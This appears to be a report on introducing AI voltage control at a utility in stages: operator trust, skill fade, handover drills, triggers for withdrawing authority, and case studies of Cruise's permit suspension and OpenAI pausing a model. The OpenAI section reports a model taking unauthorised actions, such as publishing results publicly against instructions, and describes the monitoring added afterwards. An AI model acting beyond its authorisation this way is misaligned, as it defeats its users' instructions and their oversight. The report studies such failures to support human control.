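Long-term studies of working control-room staff would be a better guide, but they are scarce. Mussi and colleagues discuss co-learning, in which operators and an AI system learn from each other over time, but acknowledge that real-world examples are still limited. They expect that operators' motivation to work with AI will depend on meaningful tasks, some autonomy and timely feedback. Infrastructure companies took part in the work, which makes these proposals more realistic but doesn't test them.

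Aviation again offers the nearest substitute. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests, from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot's control. They argue that trust rises and falls as conditions change during use, and that models that treat it as fixed miss this. A study spanning as many years in a grid control room could follow the same operators through several winters.

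### Whether expansion in stages builds trust

The case for expanding autonomy in stages is plausible. Good performance tends to raise trust, and limiting a system's authority at first lets operators see how it performs while its mistakes do little harm. Test pilots valued being able to watch Auto-GCAS work, and in the driving simulator, trust grew during the first uneventful minutes.

But Auto-GCAS is also a counterexample. It arrived in the fleet with full authority over one narrow manoeuvre, and pilots came to accept it. The Air Force did not first have ordinary pilots approve each pull-up for a year, because the system has to work when the pilot is unconscious. Years of flight tests, a familiar manoeuvre, few false activations, an off switch and stories of saves seem to have been enough. The technology did advance in steps, since earlier systems only warned pilots, but many of the people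 who had to trust it did not go through those steps themselves.

Operators can come to rely more on a system by the end of a stage for reasons other than its good performance. At Google's data centres, operators wanted the AI to act directly partly because carrying out its recommendations was too much work. Habit may also increase reliance. Eastmere's operators would see 25,920 proposals in a 90-day pilot, nearly all of them on quiet days, and could learn to press "approve" without reading them. A longer approval stage might then make them worse supervisors by the time the first storm arrives.

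Some developers want to build this adjustment into the software. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions and feedback when to check in. It asks less often about work the developer has come to trust it with and more often about unfamiliar work. A survey of 21 software engineers had found that they struggled to decide how much autonomy to give an agent and that their preferences changed over time. For a developer who can undo a bad edit, fewer interruptions could save time. On a power network, the same method would let careless approvals expand the controller's authority. This is the authority creep that Malik describes at Microsoft, driven here by the operators' own habits.

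### A study that could settle the question

Few studies compare staged and immediate introduction of the same system. A fair comparison would need several utilities using the same controller, with a narrow envelope like Eastmere's so that errors do little harm. For the first six months, operators in half the control rooms would decide whether to approve the controller's proposals. The other control rooms would keep their fixed setpoints while the controller ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden from operators. Both groups would then move to supervised action on the same day, with the same software and training.

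Researchers should assign whole control rooms at random, because operators on the same shifts share stories. If managers chose which rooms went first, they would probably choose the most enthusiastic ones. Six months into supervised action, every operator would face the same simulated shifts, including storms and planted faults such as a stuck meter. The main result would be the share of faults that operators caught in time, with needless interventions counted separately. Researchers would also collect trust ratings every month as a secondary result.

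To separate the effects of performance and habit, the simulator work should also vary the controller's reliability. Half the operators in each group would practise with a reliable version and half with one that makes several times as many errors, without knowing which they had. If reliance rose equally with both versions, habit would be the likelier cause, but if it rose mainly with the reliable one, operators would be responding to performance.

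Eastmere couldn't run this study alone. Suppose operators who had the approval stage catch 70% of planted faults and the others catch 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 independent judgements in each group. If each operator judges ten faults, and those ten judgements provide only about as much information as five independent ones, the study needs 70 operators in each group, or 140 in all. Assigning whole control rooms to groups, rather than individual operators, would raise the number further because colleagues tend to make similar mistakes.

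If the approval stage had no effect on the faults operators caught, utilities would still have reason to keep it, because rejected proposals reveal the controller's mistakes. They could then base its length on how much they were still learning about the controller, instead of waiting for operators to feel comfortable.

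## Keeping people able to take over and withdrawing authority

Once Eastmere's controller acts under supervision, operators no longer choose setpoints on ordinary days. They still have to choose one when the controller stops and its fallback, a fixed 122 volts, doesn't suit the line. For example, on the coldest evening with the 300 extra customers, the line loses 9 volts. An operator who may not have done such a calculation for a year then has to work out that only a setpoint between 123 and 126 volts keeps everyone within the legal range.

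### The hardest tasks with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why things often go badly when people have to take over from automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators also lose the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new value in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Because skills fade without use, an operator who has spent a few years only watching the automation may perform like a beginner when she takes over. At Eastmere, she might raise the setpoint, see no change because the meter is slow, raise it again and end up too high. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong.

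An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the network. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

Watching the automation is a poor substitute for running the process. Even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display that rarely changes, so alarms have to do most of the monitoring. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a failing connection slowly lowered the voltage on one of Eastmere's lines, the controller could keep raising the setpoint, and customers would notice nothing until the controller reached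 its limit.

Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Her paper presents no new experiment, but researchers have since tested the related claim that people cope worse with a failure when the system was doing more of the work.

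### The dispute over the degree of automation

As the degree of automation rises, people and software together should perform better while the software works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to resume the task after a breakdown. Higher degrees of automation were also associated with poorer situation awareness.

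The decline after a breakdown was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Eastmere makes the same change when it lets a forecasting tool set the voltage. But only two of the six experiments on this change measured performance after a breakdown, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Few of the 18 experiments used experienced operators.

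In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported contrary results from licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of help from software. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

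Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested a plant failure, while the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation software. A valve in the simulated plant didn't close, but the software that helped crews follow procedures kept working. More help from working software could well improve the response to a broken valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. Its situation awareness test assessed whether crews knew which plant measurements mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more difficulty staying involved at higher degrees of automation.

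These objections weaken the contrary result but don't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes other simulator studies that also did not find it. In one, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures and performed no worse after failures. In another, software took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and crews helped when systems failed. Experts identified 17 events in which a crew had probably lost track of what the plant was doing, but closer analysis did not show the expected decline in performance.

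The two groups may therefore have measured different situations. Professional crews know the plant, work as a team and have trained for equipment failures, so they may cope with extensive automation as long as it fails in ways they recognise. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple ones, and that data from simple tasks therefore can't predict how people will perform in a complex plant.

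The experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Replying to their critics, Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of automated driving research where most studies used a car that entered an unexpected mode. Only two tested deeper failures, such as automation that operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Skraaning (2024) presented plans in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* to test nuclear operators on such failures, including automatic systems that work against each other.

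None of this research follows the same operators through years in which their skills go unused, which was Bainbridge's main concern. A utility therefore has to test its own staff to find out how well they will take over in the third winter of autonomous operation.

### Testing whether operators can take over

Eastmere needs unannounced drills, because operators who expect a handover will prepare for it. On a mild afternoon, when 122 volts suits every line, a supervisor can safely switch off the controller at one substation without warning. She records how long the operator takes to notice, whether he can tell who is now controlling the voltage, and which setpoint he chooses.

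Operators should practise harder cases in a simulator. In some of them, the controller should keep running but make mistakes, for example because a meter is stuck or the network map omits 300 customers. Operators who practise only clean shutdowns are not prepared for the failures that are hardest to see. Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a real system's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the supervisor should tell operators about each live drill as soon as it ends.

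Suppose Eastmere's 12 operators each do four drills a year and correct the voltage in time in all 48. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. It could be higher if the drills resemble one another, and one operator who struggles may not show up in the average.

Regular periods of manual control keep operators' skills from fading between drills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impossible. If one operator per shift ran one substation by hand for half an hour, Eastmere's ten substations would be under manual control for 1.5 of their combined 240 operating hours each day, or only 0.6%. Operators learn little from a quiet half hour at four in the morning, so some of these periods should fall during the evening peak, with the usual voltage limits still in force.

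Software can also return work to people when conditions call for it, an approach called adaptive automation. The literature presents it as a promising remedy for lost skills and complacency, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned or conducted a review of it. One possible trigger is high operator workload, but in that case the software normally takes on more work. A utility that wants its staff to practice therefore has to schedule practice for times when they are not busy.

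Eastmere also has to limit how many substations one operator supervises, and it should base the limit on the worst hour. Suppose it decides that no customer should have a voltage outside the legal range for more than 30 minutes after a handover. In drills, operators take 10 minutes to understand the situation and then four minutes to set the voltage at each substation, so one person can cover (30 − 10) / 4 = 5 substations. If understanding the situation takes 15 minutes, the limit falls to three.

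A storm can stop the controller at all ten substations at once, so even the more generous limit requires two operators within reach at any hour, not counting anyone on call an hour's drive away. The drills should include the phone calls and repair crews of a real storm, or the four-minute figure will be too optimistic.

### Triggers for reducing authority

Good operators can compensate for a controller whose performance is declining, so a utility also needs rules for reducing the controller's authority before operators have to do so. It should write these rules before expansion, while no one yet has savings from the controller to protect.

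The clearest reason to withdraw authority is a breach of limits. If the controller executes a setpoint outside 119 to 124 volts, the software that enforces the range has failed, and Eastmere should switch the controller off at every substation that uses the same software. Before any breach, operators may start to override more commands than usual. The inputs may also drift away from those in the calibration data, for example as more households install heat pumps, and the forecast ranges then miss the true voltage more often than one time in ten. A new model version or gaps in the log can leave the company with no valid evidence about a controller, even if it seems to be working well.

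Eastmere writes these three triggers for each substation:

| Trigger | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable illegal voltage | Two days with a failure within a 30-day period | Return to action after approval |
| Rising overrides | 10 overrides in 30 days, when about 4 is normal | Return to action after approval while engineers find the reason |
| Missing records | No complete record for 15 minutes | Fixed setpoint of 122 volts until recording works again |

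The first threshold follows from Eastmere's earlier decision to accept a failure on one day in 90. A controller that exactly meets this standard has about a 4% chance of at least two such days in any given 30. If it deteriorates to one bad day in ten, the chance rises to 82%. The threshold will therefore catch a serious decline quickly but also cause some false alarms. Over twelve 30-day periods, an acceptable controller has about a 40% chance of losing its authority at least once, and operators then spend 4.8 hours on approvals each day until it is restored. Eastmere could require three bad days instead, but it would respond more slowly to a real decline.

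If overrides occur at random and average four every 30 days, fewer than 1% of 30-day periods would have ten or more. A fall in overrides also needs attention, since operators may have stopped checking the system.

The third trigger skips the approval stage because an operator's approval doesn't restore the record. The controller may be choosing good setpoints when the log fails, but nobody could show this later.

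Any operator on duty should be able to lower the controller's authority without asking anyone. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned a colleague first. Only the head of network operations should restore the authority, after engineers have found the cause. Operators will probably lower it unnecessarily at times, but that is easier to correct than lowering it too late.

### Which changes require earlier stages again

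A change to the system can also undo the evidence for its authority without any trigger firing. How much Eastmere has to repeat depends on which part of the evidence the change affects:

| Change | What Eastmere repeats |
|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the model and settings alone | A replay of last month's records, which must give identical results |
| New model version | Replay, shadow mode, the approval stage and the count of 270 days |
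| Wider range of setpoints | The hazard review, then approval of every setpoint in the added part |
| One more line arrangement | Calibration, shadow mode and approval in that arrangement |
| Another substation | Shadow mode and approval at that substation |
| New purpose, such as reducing energy losses | Everything, starting with the hazard review |
| Fewer or less experienced operators | Handover drills and the limit on substations per operator |

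If Eastmere installed every quarterly update, the controller would never complete the 270 days or leave the approval stage. Eastmere can instead install one new version every year or two, keeping the old version in service while the new one runs in shadow mode. If an update repairs a dangerous fault, the old version can't stay in service, so the line should use the fixed setpoint while the new version qualifies.

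The last row is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. But if supervised action was safe partly because two experienced people were watching, replacing one of them with a trainee also changes the system.

In California, a company must file a request called an Advice Letter before it starts a driverless passenger service or substantially changes an existing one, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Cruise LLC and Waymo LLC to conduct commercial passenger service* (2023). The state's experience with one of these two companies also shows how a regulator can take authority away.

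### Cruise's permits in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits them to carry passengers. The CPUC's first permit for paid driverless rides let Cruise use 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could not carry passengers in hail, sleet, snow, or heavy rain, fog or smoke. These conditions formed an operating envelope much like Eastmere's.

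On 10 August 2023, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* expanded the conditions in which Cruise could run its paid service. Waymo received a similar expansion that day. Commissioners had twice delayed the vote to seek better data on stalled cars that blocked traffic and robotaxis that drove into fire scenes, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*. San Francisco's transport officials had urged them to keep the restrictions and, Transport Topics reports, called the cars a "developmental technology that is not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment".

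The vote let Waymo and Cruise collect fares around the clock, which gave them a reason to run more cars. It changed less than the headlines suggested, because both companies could already offer free driverless rides in the city at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, Cruise said its car had classified the impact as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. Pulling over to reach a safe state added to her injuries because the system had misidentified the situation, though it can be a sensible response to a minor collision. The stalled cars and blocked fire scenes that worried the CPUC would not have revealed this fault.

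Cruise then showed officials a video of the accident. According to Fortune (2024), a law firm that Cruise hired found that the company had intended to play the whole video, but that poor connections sometimes interrupted it. Staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". According to Dan Luu's summary of the firm's report, the DMV complained that it learned of the dragging only from another agency.

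According to Cruise's summary, the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Its finding on intent therefore deserves some caution, but its criticism is more credible because it was criticizing its own client.

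On 24 October, 75 days after the expansion, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to meet the DMV's requirements before it could return. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, which put the company back at an earlier stage.

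The CPUC opened a case over the disclosures, and a filing by Cruise (2024) shows that the company offered to settle on 5 January. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle that case, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The other consequences were much larger. Nine senior figures left and Cruise cut 24% of its staff, according to Carscoops, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

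Because California issued separate permits for each stage, it could quickly reduce Cruise's authority without inventing a new penalty. But for part of the three weeks after the accident, the DMV did not know about the dragging and so could not act on it. Waymo kept its permits and went on to build the safety record that researchers later analysed. Eastmere should give its regulator the complete record of any serious incident within a fixed time, along with a plain statement of what the controller did wrong, so that officials do not have to search the record for it.

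### How OpenAI paused a model and restored access

A company can also withdraw authority from its own system before a regulator intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to it and found that it took actions its users had not authorised. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. Tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

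During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. After finding that the model remembered its instructions less well as a task went on, OpenAI also trained it to keep following them over long tasks. A new monitor reviewed the model's whole sequence of actions and could pause a session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user could let the work continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

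OpenAI had previously relied on checking actions individually, but actions that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. Eastmere's hourly limit on voltage changes deals with a simple version of this problem.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored access for limited internal use, under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

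The order of these steps is sound, and few companies have described such a return in as much detail. But OpenAI judged its own system and did not publish the number of replayed cases or the share that the safeguards caught. The replays also differed from the original events because the model behaves partly at random. Tests built from past incidents can show that known problems have become rarer, but they reveal less about new ones. A few weeks without a serious event would be far less evidence than Eastmere requires for one voltage setpoint.

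OpenAI could easily pause the model because only some of its own staff were using it, and they could work without it. A utility has to keep supplying every customer while its controller is paused.

### Preparing for withdrawal before expanding

Withdrawing the controller's authority becomes harder as operators who can run the network by hand leave. Eastmere needs two of them on duty at all hours in a storm, which requires about ten full-time staff. It starts with 12 who can set voltages by hand. If two leave each year and their replacements only ever supervise the controller, eight will be left by the end of the second year, too few to cover a storm. The company would have lost this ability without anyone deciding to give it up, and the controller's good performance would have hidden the loss.

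Returning to an earlier stage can also take more staff than the company has. Existing operators can handle one substation's approvals for a few weeks, but approvals for all ten would need about ten more full-time staff. If Eastmere finds a fault that affects every substation, it can't return them all to the approval stage, so it has to use the fixed setpoint and reserve its operators for the lines that the setpoint doesn't suit.

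The network itself may come to depend on the controller. Suppose Eastmere lets more customers connect solar panels because the controller can lower the setpoint at noon, and the midday rise on a line grows from 3 volts to 6. With the controller's setpoint at 119 volts at noon, the last customer gets 125. With the fallback setpoint of 122, that customer would get 128, two volts above the legal limit. Only a fixed setpoint of 120 volts would keep that customer's voltage legal both at noon in summer and on a winter evening, and it would leave no margin. After a few more solar connections, no fixed setpoint would work.

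Operators may also resist supervision-only jobs. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She describes monitoring as very boring but very responsible work, with little chance to build the skills needed for that responsibility. A utility that wants experienced operators to stay has to give them some real control, so the manual periods help with retention as well as with maintaining skills.

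Before it moves to a second substation, Eastmere should set a minimum of ten operators who have passed a handover drill in the past six months, and train new recruits on manual control before they supervise the AI. It should check every new solar connection against the fallback setpoint as well as the controller. Its contract should let it keep an old model version or switch the controller off without a penalty. The cost of drills and spare staff will reduce the savings in the business case and may make it less attractive.

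Once a year, on a day with normal weather, Eastmere switches off the controller at all ten substations for a full shift. One team runs the substations without it while a second team handles a simulated storm. If either team can't keep customers' voltages within legal limits, the company doesn't extend the controller to more substations until that team can.
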